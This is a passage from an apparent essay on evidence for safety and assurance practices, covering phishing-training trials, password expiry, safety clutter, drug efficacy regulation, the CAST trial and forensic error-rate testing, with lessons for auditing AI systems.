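Even a complete record would not show what audits change. Suppose that the average impact ratio for black applicants at New York employers rose from 0.78 before the hiring law to 0.86 two years later. If the ratio at the same companies' offices in Chicago, where the law does not apply, rose from 0.79 to 0.85, then 0.06 of New York's 0.08 increase probably had some other cause, such as better software, and the law's effect was closer to 0.02. This comparison could still miss some of the law's benefit if a company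 used the audited software in both cities, because the law would then have helped applicants in Chicago too.

Nobody can make this calculation with the published audits, because they date only from when the law took effect, cover only employers that chose to post them, and omit hiring decisions made without the software. An employer that dropped a biased tool and went back to biased managers would disappear from the record, even if its applicants were no better off.

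Edelman had a comparison group but could show only that the seal was a poor guide for visitors, not whether getting it made a site better or worse, because the sites that applied differed from those that didn't. Random assignment would solve this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* says a true test of its framework would be a randomised study that follows AI systems over time, helps organisations make the recommended changes, and compares the results with another approach or with what the organisations already do. The paper leaves this for later because it would take years.

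New York could run a simpler trial of enforcement. The department cannot inspect every employer at once, so it could choose by lottery which to inspect first. A year later, researchers could send matched fictitious applications to both groups, with names that suggest different races or sexes, and count the interview invitations. This would measure discrimination directly, including at employers that had stopped using software or had never posted an audit.

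## Safety and security routines kept without evidence

Organisations keep many safety routines without good evidence that they work. They buy some of these routines from suppliers, but others, such as requiring staff to change their passwords every 90 days, make nobody any money. A weak practice can therefore survive without a persuasive seller.

### Phishing training

A phishing email tricks people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, a method known as *embedded training*. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these exercises monthly. Supplying the exercises is a multi-billion-dollar industry.

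In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either general advice or advice about that particular email, either as a page to read or as questions to answer.

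The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the control group's. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues found that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5%, a result unlikely to be due to chance. But the choice of email had a far larger effect than the training.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
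|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change in vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker may need only one click. Suppose 14% of untrained staff and 12.3% of trained staff click on a typical phishing email. If their decisions are independent, an attacker who emails 20 people has a 95% chance of getting at least one click if they are untrained and a 93% chance if they are trained.

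More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a suspicious link than people in the same groups who had not. Careful people may be more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid suspicious links, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the reading-only lessons did no better than those who didn't.

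About 44% of staff never clicked on a fake email, so many people in the "trained" groups never saw a lesson. The trial therefore measured the effect of running the programme, which is what an employer pays for. The effect on people who saw a lesson could have been larger.

The centre also required staff to take a security course every year. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This is weaker evidence, because everyone had to take the course and the same pattern would appear if its benefits never faded. However, earlier studies found that people forget such training within months.

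Much of the earlier, more favourable evidence came from volunteers in laboratories or from comparisons of the same staff over time. For example, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long study that used more than 13,000 fake emails and took a round sent before the training as its baseline. Such comparisons can mislead because emails vary so much in difficulty. If an employer sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December, clicks could fall from 31% to 2% without anyone learning anything. Comparing trained staff with an untrained group that gets the same emails solves this problem.

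Other large trials also suggest that the lessons do little. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not help and may have made people more likely to fall for phishing.

Proofpoint, which supplied the San Diego lessons, responded that learning science makes the results predictable. That may be a good criticism of how employers use the training, but the lessons came from Proofpoint's own library or were adapted from it. Employers also have reasons to continue regardless of results, because the exercises help them satisfy regulators and insurers.

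### Forced password changes

Organisations began requiring regular password changes decades ago for sensible reasons. A new password should lock out anyone who has stolen the old one, and an attacker with a slow computer might need more than 90 days to guess a password. But this protection depends on the new password being hard to work out from the old one.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this with scrambled password records from old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change passwords every three months. They recovered many of the passwords, then wrote a program that took an old password and tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". The program learned which changes to try first from four-fifths of the accounts, and they tested it on the rest.

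Across 7,752 accounts, the program worked out 41% of the new passwords, in an average of less than three seconds each. This speed requires unlimited guesses, which an attacker might have after stealing an encrypted file. Websites often lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program could still break 17% of the accounts in an average of fewer than five guesses.

The 41% figure leaves out about 2,600 accounts for which Zhang and colleagues did not recover a usable old password. If the program had failed on all of those, its success rate would have been about 31%. At either rate, most password changes would have defeated this particular attack, though they could not undo harm the attacker had already done.

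Forced password changes may also lead people to write passwords down or choose weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues could not measure this because they had no similar accounts exempt from the rule to compare. Their study shows that changing passwords protects accounts much less than people had assumed, but it does not show that the rule does more harm than good.

#### How long the rule lasted

In 2017 the US standards agency NIST said organisations "should not" make users change passwords periodically, which in NIST's terms discourages the practice without forbidding it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the wording to "shall not", which anyone claiming to follow the guidelines must obey. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

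Some organizations justified frequent password changes by the fact that they already required them. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues why the agency recommended frequent changes. They replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days. Cranor gave the agency's information officers research that included Zhang and colleagues' study.

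Official bodies also disagreed about regular password changes. According to *On Password Expiration* (m33x, 2019), the payment-card industry's security standard and Germany's information security agency, the BSI, still supported them two years after NIST had advised against them. A company that followed one authority could therefore fail another's audit.

The BSI dropped its advice on password expiry in early 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues surveyed German companies before and after the change (*Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, 2023). Judging by how respondents described their password policies, 39 of 52 companies made passwords expire in 2019 and 28 of 72 did in 2023. When asked directly in 2023, 45% of 80 respondents said their company still had the rule. All were readers of the BSI's newsletter who had volunteered for the survey, so the rule was probably more common among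 other companies.

Some companies had a good reason to keep requiring regular password changes. The BSI still allows the rule where a company cannot detect compromised accounts, and 25 of the 66 companies that answered a question about detection had no technical checks for compromised accounts. But of the 36 respondents who explained why their company kept the rule, 17 simply thought it improved security, and others said that executives, customers or official requirements demanded it. One company that was abandoning the rule said its auditor still had to be convinced.

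The survey suggests that companies respond when an authority they follow changes its advice, but that auditors can slow them down. The same could happen in AI assurance if a standard names a test and auditors keep requiring it after researchers find that it misses important faults.

### Safety clutter

*Safety clutter* is the procedures, documents, roles and activities that organisations maintain in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. The safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues coined the term in 2018, as Lingard recounts in *What is safety clutter, really?* For example, after a worker falls from a tall ladder, a builder might require a signed form for every ladder, including the two-step one in the office, where the form is clutter even though it may be useful for tall ladders.

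Rae and colleagues, drawing on organisations they had studied, argue that safety clutter accumulates because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of those organisations demanded evidence before adding an activity. Managers look responsible when they add a form after an accident, but they may be blamed for the next accident if they remove it.

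Suppose a company adds ten requirements a year and removes 5% of the existing ones. The total will grow towards 200, where removals equal additions. If every requirement instead lapsed after five years unless someone showed that it worked, the company would never have more than 50 unproven requirements. But it could lose useful ones whose benefits are hard to prove.

Later research on construction found a similar pattern. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that companies often responded to serious incidents with broad requirements that also covered work without the relevant risk. One safety coordinator described a policy that was still in force even though people no longer worked that way.

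These studies give a plausible account of how clutter builds up, but they do not show that removing it would prevent injuries. A builder with 40 sites could test this by dropping a disputed form at 20 of them, chosen at random. Inspectors who don't know which sites dropped the form would then count serious hazards on unannounced visits, since injuries might be too rare to give a clear answer.

Asking staff which routines are useful is a poor substitute for evidence. *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast about the 2018 paper, lists contribution, confidence and consensus as ways to judge an activity. Confidence and consensus can mislead, because people may confidently agree on a mistaken belief. Employees in several studies liked phishing exercises, and many German companies sincerely believed that password changes improved security.

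### Probative blindness

*Probative blindness* occurs when a safety activity gives people much more confidence than its ability to reveal problems justifies. Clutter, by contrast, may waste time without misleading anyone. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) gives the example of the Boeing 787's batteries. The manufacturer scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles inside its cells and rejected fewer than 1%. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' settings were too coarse to show these defects. A clean scan was therefore almost no evidence that a battery was sound, and a clean test of a chatbot can be similarly uninformative.

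People can also explain away the results of a test that works. In 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether cement had sealed an oil well. The pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, which indicated a leak, but the crew attributed this to a supposed "bladder effect". They tested a different pipe and accepted its steady reading, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, and 11 people died.

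Rae and Alexander developed the idea from investigations of these two cases, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and four deaths in an Australian home-insulation programme. They listed the safety activities in each case and selected those that were carried out to learn about a relevant danger but did not change the beliefs of those in charge. They then looked for common conditions, such as strong prior confidence that the system was safe, or too little time to fix any problem the activity might reveal.

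The cases show that probative blindness happens, but not how common it is or what causes it. Rae and Alexander chose only serious accidents and incidents, and say that the same conditions exist in many organisations that have not had one. They call their explanations "cautious hypotheses" and recommend studying ordinary safety work. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) similarly say that their whole field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress.

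It is hard to tell from ordinary work whether an inspection is effective, because a good inspection of a sound battery leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, just as an ineffective one does. Planted faults would help distinguish good inspections from ineffective ones. The manufacturer could have put a battery with a known wrinkle into the production line and checked whether the scan detected it.

### What a narrow trial can miss

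A routine may have benefits that researchers did not measure. For example, a weekly safety meeting might encourage a new employee to report a problem, even if the meeting itself never uncovers one. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) argues that preventing injuries is only part of the purpose of safety work.

Phishing exercises may keep people alert. The San Diego trial could not measure this benefit, because the control group received the same fake emails as everyone else. A better test would be to send no fake emails to some randomly chosen departments for a year, then send the same one to all departments. Even if the exercises do help, a cheaper reminder might work as well. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Ho et al., 2024) reports that trained employees did no better than those who only got emails warning them about the consequences of failing future tests.

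The exercises may also teach people to report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports allowed a large company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, but Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Suppose a real phishing email reaches 1,000 people, 140 of whom would click at a steady rate over four hours. About 35 people will have clicked if the company deletes the email after an hour, but only about 12 if faster reporting lets it delete the email after 20 minutes. Faster reporting would then prevent 23 clicks, compared with 17 for a 1.7-point lower failure rate. A trial could test this by comparing how quickly trained and untrained departments report a new phishing email, and how many harmless emails they report by mistake.

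The exercises might also deter carelessness. The medical centre told staff that their results would not affect their jobs, so its trial provides little evidence about exercises with penalties. An employer could test deterrence by telling some departments to expect frequent checks and others to expect few, then covertly measuring carelessness in both.

Duplicate checks can be useful. If two inspectors each catch 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. A company can find out whether the second inspector is worth paying by recording which faults only that inspector finds.

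Supporters of a routine should say in advance which benefit they expect, because otherwise they can respond to every disappointing trial by suggesting a different benefit. They should also compare the routine with other uses of the same money. Ho and colleagues suggest hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. An employer could give these tools to some departments and phishing exercises to others at equal cost, then hire testers to see how many accounts they could take over in each group.

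## How medicine came to require proof of efficacy

Until 1962, American companies could sell a new drug without showing that it worked. Doctors relied on experience, advertising and the opinions of respected colleagues to judge drugs. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs were effective, so medicine has decades of experience with an industry that must produce such evidence.

### Seals and testimonials

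In 1905 the American Medical Association began charging drug manufacturers a fee to evaluate their products. Drugs that passed could carry a seal and advertise in the association's journal. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* explains that the association's experts wanted clinical studies but could neither afford them nor require manufacturers to do them. They relied heavily on the opinions of eminent specialists instead. The association ended the programme in 1955, and drug advertising in its journals boomed.

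The government had little power over false claims. A 1912 law banned false promises of a cure only if the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that some diabetics took instead of insulin. The seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of these letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

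In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. The mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

The 1938 law did not require evidence that a drug worked, and the studies that companies submitted were often very poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company would give samples to a local doctor, who would write back that eight patients had taken the drug and "they all got along fine." Many patients recover without any drug, so such letters were almost worthless as evidence that the drug worked.

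Better ways to test treatments already existed. In 1948 British researchers published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis. They did not have enough of the drug for everyone, so they chose at random who would get it. This prevented doctors from giving the drug to their healthier patients, which would have made it look more effective than it was. But three years later, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

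### The 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1958, mainly because of high prices. Companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, which drew attention to how bad much of the research was. Kefauver's proposed reforms made slow progress until the thalidomide disaster.

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to let it go on sale in the United States, but about 20,000 Americans took it as an experimental drug, many without knowing it was experimental. Congress passed the new drug law unanimously in October 1962.

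Thalidomide helped people sleep, so a requirement to prove efficacy would not have kept it off the market. The disaster gave Congress a reason to act quickly, and Kefauver's hearings had already made the case for an efficacy rule.

The 1962 law reversed the default, so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. It also required "substantial evidence" that the drug had the effect its maker claimed. In American law this phrase describes a fairly low standard, but Congress defined it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Junod reports that the industry accepted this wording in a last-minute compromise without realising how much it would require of companies.

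The FDA later set out what a well-controlled study needs, including a stated aim, a fair way of assigning patients to groups, and a comparison. The current rule, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, explains that researchers must separate a drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation and changes that would have happened anyway. The comparison group can receive a placebo, no treatment or a treatment known to work. Researchers can also use past patients as the comparison if the disease's course is predictable enough. The original rule gave the example of acute childhood leukaemia, which then had a high and predictable death rate.

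### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had reviewed only for safety since 1938. About 4,000 of these were still on sale, along with thousands of copies that companies had launched without applying to the FDA. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and 30 expert panels examined the best evidence that manufacturers could supply.

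The panels judged about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1973. Only 434 drugs had adequate evidence for every use their makers claimed. Other drugs could still be useful, since a drug sold for five conditions might work for one of them. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* quotes the FDA's own count that about 2,225 of some 3,400 drugs had proved effective for at least one use by 1984. Some of the remaining drugs, about a third of the total, were still under review. According to Junod, the FDA removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations.

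Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, became popular without good evidence that it worked. Its maker, Upjohn, told a federal appeals court that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed it and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses since 1957. Thirty experts had unanimously concluded that it was ineffective as a combination, and one of its ingredients could cause rashes and liver problems. Upjohn submitted 54 documents in its defence, many of them testimonials. In *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch*, Chief Judge Phillips (1970) ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence.

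This ruling came more than a year after the experts' verdict was published. Upjohn was selling about $30 million worth of Panalba and similar combinations a year, so it had good reason to delay the ruling. Other companies also demanded hearings. To avoid holding thousands of them, the FDA refused a hearing unless the company could point to evidence from well-controlled studies. By the end of 1971 it had handled dozens of requests and granted none.

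The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1973 but ruled that one manufacturer had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. Justice Lewis Powell worried that the FDA might use strict rules to remove a useful drug without hearing the experts who supported it.

Some cases took far longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision in May 2026 on tablets combining two kinds of hormone, in a case whose original docket number dates from 1976. Five other proceedings are still open, and the drugs can stay on sale in the meantime. Requiring evidence before a product goes on sale avoids this problem, because delay then costs the seller money. Similarly, testing AI assurers before regulators and insurers rely on them would be easier than removing established firms later.

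### When a good measurement hides a bad drug

A company can run a well-controlled study and still measure the wrong thing. A *surrogate measure* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes because strokes take years to appear.

In the 1980s cardiologists treated the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate for preventing death. This seemed sensible because heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were about four times as likely to die as those without them, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening or troublesome rhythm problems, and many doctors also gave them to patients with few or no symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers'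 estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether these drugs and a third, moricizine, saved lives. A US government health institute sponsored it, and enrolment began in 1987. According to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, researchers first gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors with extra beats and kept only the patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug that had worked or to take a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient in the main trial.

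The researchers planned to enrol 4,400 patients and designed their main statistical test to detect only a benefit. A separate monitoring board added a warning threshold for harm before it had seen any data. In April 1989, when only about 15% of the expected deaths had occurred, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

| Result after an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
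|---|---|---|
| Died | 56 (7.4%) | 25 (3.4%) |
| Survived a cardiac arrest | 7 | 1 |
| Died or had an arrest because of an irregular heartbeat (included above) | 43 | 16 |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 25 patients. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed. A cardiologist with 50 such patients would have expected about two deaths in ten months without the drugs and four with them. Four deaths would not have seemed strange among patients with damaged hearts, and the doctor would have seen every patient's heart tracing improve.

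Moricizine looked slightly beneficial in 1989, so the researchers kept testing it. In the original trial, everyone took a drug during the first weeks, so nobody could tell whether starting the drug was dangerous. The new version included a placebo group from the beginning. In the first two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and three on placebo.

CAST is usually explained as a case of experts trusting a plausible theory too much. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) discusses a different reading by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who argues that drug companies' influence on the research was to blame. Maloney gives this some support, reporting that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would worsen heart rhythms. Both explanations could be true, and a trial that counts deaths protects patients in either case.

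A smaller trial could have served as a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a test of lorcainide, a similar drug. Nine of the 48 patients given the drug died, compared with one of the 47 given a placebo. The researchers still concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent". They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, partly because the company had dropped the drug for commercial reasons.

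Some surrogates, unlike the extra heartbeats in CAST, have correctly predicted that a drug would save lives. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, before anyone knew whether it would save lives. In 1994 a Scandinavian trial of another statin in 4,444 heart patients found that 8% of those on the drug died over about five years, compared with 12% on placebo. Cholesterol and extra heartbeats had both looked like reasonable surrogates, and researchers needed trials that counted deaths to learn which one was reliable.

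CAST's result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

AI assurance relies heavily on surrogate measures, such as the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses or the number of weaknesses developers fix after a red team finds them. Improving these measures may reduce actual harm, as lowering cholesterol reduces heart attacks. Or it may not, as with the drugs tested in CAST, which suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. Nobody has run an equivalent trial in AI assurance to find out.

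### Choosing the outcome in advance

Researchers can also make a useless drug look good by measuring many outcomes and emphasising the best one. If each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, and the outcomes are independent, a trial with ten outcomes has a 22% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.975¹⁰). With 20 outcomes, the chance is 40%.

To prevent this, researchers can publicly name their main outcome before they see the results. A 1997 law created an American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for this purpose, and leading medical journals later required registration for publication.

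*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the government institute that sponsored CAST. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

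Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, researchers might have presented such a benefit as the main result. This shows that they had an opportunity to pick a flattering outcome, but it doesn't show that earlier researchers did so.

Because registration and publication date coincide perfectly, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running trials. Several of the later trials began in the early 1990s, before the registry existed, so their researchers could not have registered an outcome at the start.

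The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Judging by Kaplan and Irvin's list, ten of the 17 earlier successful trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or artery width, whereas later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But this change cannot fully explain the drop in successes, because among the trials that counted such events, about half of the earlier ones succeeded, compared with one of 21 later ones.

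Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish cause. A more direct test would count how often a trial's main outcome changed between its original plan and its published paper. The 8% success rate is also unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

### What the drug law leaves out

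The 1962 law covers the claims companies make for drugs, so a surgeon can introduce a new operation without a trial. In 2002 Bruce Moseley and colleagues published a study of 180 patients with arthritic knees. Some had a common operation to clean out the joint, and others had a sham operation in which the surgeon only made cuts in the skin. The real operation relieved pain no better than the sham. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has never approved, and sellers of dietary supplements do not have to prove efficacy.

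Medical devices have had their own law since 1976. The riskiest new devices need evidence of safety and effectiveness, but many others can go on sale if they are similar enough to an existing device, often without a clinical trial. DePuy sold a metal hip implant in the United States through this route and recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. A similar rule for AI assurance would let people accept a new red-teaming method because it resembled an older one, even if nobody had tested either method.

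The FDA also accepts weaker evidence when patients cannot wait. People with AIDS campaigned in the 1980s for earlier access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the FDA introduced *accelerated approval*. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug has shown an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then usually has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

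The record of these drugs is mixed. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 that of 46 cancer uses the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017, 20 had since been shown to help patients live longer or better. Some of the others may also work, but patients had been taking them for at least five years without knowing whether they did. Drugs can also be slow to leave the market after a follow-up trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

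### Did the law prevent useful drugs?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the efficacy rule had done more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. He used earlier trends to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it. He also found little sign that the new drugs were better than the old ones. By his account, patients lost far more from missing out on new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

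This is a serious objection because the harm he describes is hard to see. People notice when a bad drug injures someone, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a company had not abandoned a drug.

One reply is that drug innovation also slowed in countries without the rule. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain between the early and late 1960s. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law roughly halved research productivity, which is a large loss but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

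Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is more doubtful. He judged how many old drugs had been ineffective partly from their sales, reasoning that doctors would learn from experience to stop prescribing drugs that did not work. But Panalba sold well for 12 years, and doctors using encainide could not see that it was killing patients. The expert panels looked at studies instead of sales and found far more unsupported claims than Peltzman's method would suggest.

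The burden of the rule also depends on how regulators apply it. Junod notes that complaints about a "drug lag" in the 1970s made FDA officials more willing to meet companies before their final trials. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. This funding arrangement resembles an auditee-pays model, except that a company seeking US approval cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

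### What AI assurance could borrow

The system worked mainly because of four parts: a gatekeeper that could keep a product off the market, a burden of proof on the seller, a comparison group, and outcomes chosen in advance. American medicine at times had some of these without the others. The medical association controlled access to its advertising pages but could not demand studies. After 1938 the FDA could block unsafe drugs, but companies could still support their claims for a drug with testimonials.

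A gatekeeper can require proof of efficacy no matter how often harm occurs. An insurer, for example, could refuse reports from any AI assurer that has not shown it can find faults. Researchers can also name an outcome in advance, whether common or rare, if they define it clearly enough to recognise it.

Trials with comparison groups usually need frequent, countable outcomes. CAST's designers wanted 4,400 patients because they expected 11% of those on placebo to die suddenly within three years. If the risk had been 100 times lower, they would have needed roughly 440,000 patients to detect the same proportional benefit. There are too few frontier developers for such a trial to show whether audits prevent AI catastrophes. Past experience cannot replace the comparison group, because nobody knows how many catastrophes to expect without audits.

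A gatekeeper that demanded such a trial would have to reject every assurer or quietly stop enforcing the rule. It could instead ask for results that assurers can produce in large numbers, such as the share of planted faults they find and how often they raise false alarms. Because those results are surrogates for preventing harm, the gatekeeper could make its acceptance provisional, as the FDA does with accelerated approval. It could accept an assurer's reports for a fixed period, require a follow-up study of common harms at the developers the assurer audits, and let the acceptance lapse automatically if the study is late or finds no benefit.

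## How courts, insurers and regulators made experts submit to tests

Drug companies began running proper trials because the FDA could keep their products off the market. In other fields, judges could refuse to hear forensic examiners, insurers paid for tests that embarrassed car makers, and Congress sent inspectors into financial audit firms.

### Forensic science

For decades, forensic examiners told juries that a fingerprint, hair or bitemark came from the defendant. These claims were hard to check because a court rarely learns for certain who left a fingerprint. A conviction seemed to confirm the match, even when the jury had convicted because of the examiner's testimony.

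DNA analysis became a reliable way to check forensic examiners' testimony only after a court had rejected DNA evidence. In the late 1980s, laboratories had no consistent rule for deciding whether two DNA samples matched. A New York court refused to admit such evidence in 1989, and scientists then developed reliable procedures. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described this history in a 2016 report to President Obama. By then, DNA tests on old evidence had cleared 342 people, many of whom had been convicted partly on forensic examiners' testimony.

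DNA testing also allowed the FBI to check its own hair examiners, who compared hairs under a microscope. In 2002 the bureau found that 11% of the hairs they had matched came from different people. A later FBI review found that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which their testimony helped the prosecution, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and nine had already been executed.

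The second figure mostly reflects examiners who claimed more certainty than their method could support, and does not mean that 96% of the matches were wrong. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or reports, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015).

In 2009 a committee set up at Congress's request concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person with high certainty (National Academies, *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*, 2009). The committee thought courts could not fix the problem because they decide one case at a time. It proposed an independent national institute to run research and set standards, but Congress never created one.

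PCAST went further in 2016 and specified how to test methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. Researchers should give many examiners many samples whose true source is known, and count the mistakes. PCAST said that experience, certification and professional codes cannot substitute for such tests. It also said that, without a measured error rate, a statement that two samples look alike is "scientifically meaningless".

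#### Testing fingerprint examiners

The FBI had already tested fingerprint examiners this way, after a public mistake. In May 2004 it arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, because examiners had matched his fingerprint to one connected with the Madrid train bombings. He had nothing to do with the attack. In 2006, about a century after police began using fingerprints, an internal FBI committee recommended testing examiners.

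*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in 224 they did not. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, or call the prints inconclusive or too poor to use.

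Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. More experienced examiners were not significantly more accurate. Certified examiners reached a conclusion more often than uncertified ones, but with similar accuracy.

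In the same study, no two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. A second examiner would be less likely to catch a wrong exclusion, because some pairs misled many examiners. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of the matching pairs they saw, including those with prints too poor to compare. If their mistakes had been independent, two examiners would both have been wrong about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%, so a second examiner would cut these errors about sixfold instead of nineteenfold.

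A follow-up, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (2025), used a larger fingerprint database and 156 examiners. False matches were still rare, at 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, but one examiner made most of them. A low average error rate for the profession can therefore hide an unreliable examiner, and a short test may not find that person. The average examiner in the first study judged 33 non-matching pairs. Someone who wrongly matches 1% of such pairs has about a 72% chance of judging that many without a mistake.

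#### What a low error rate leaves out

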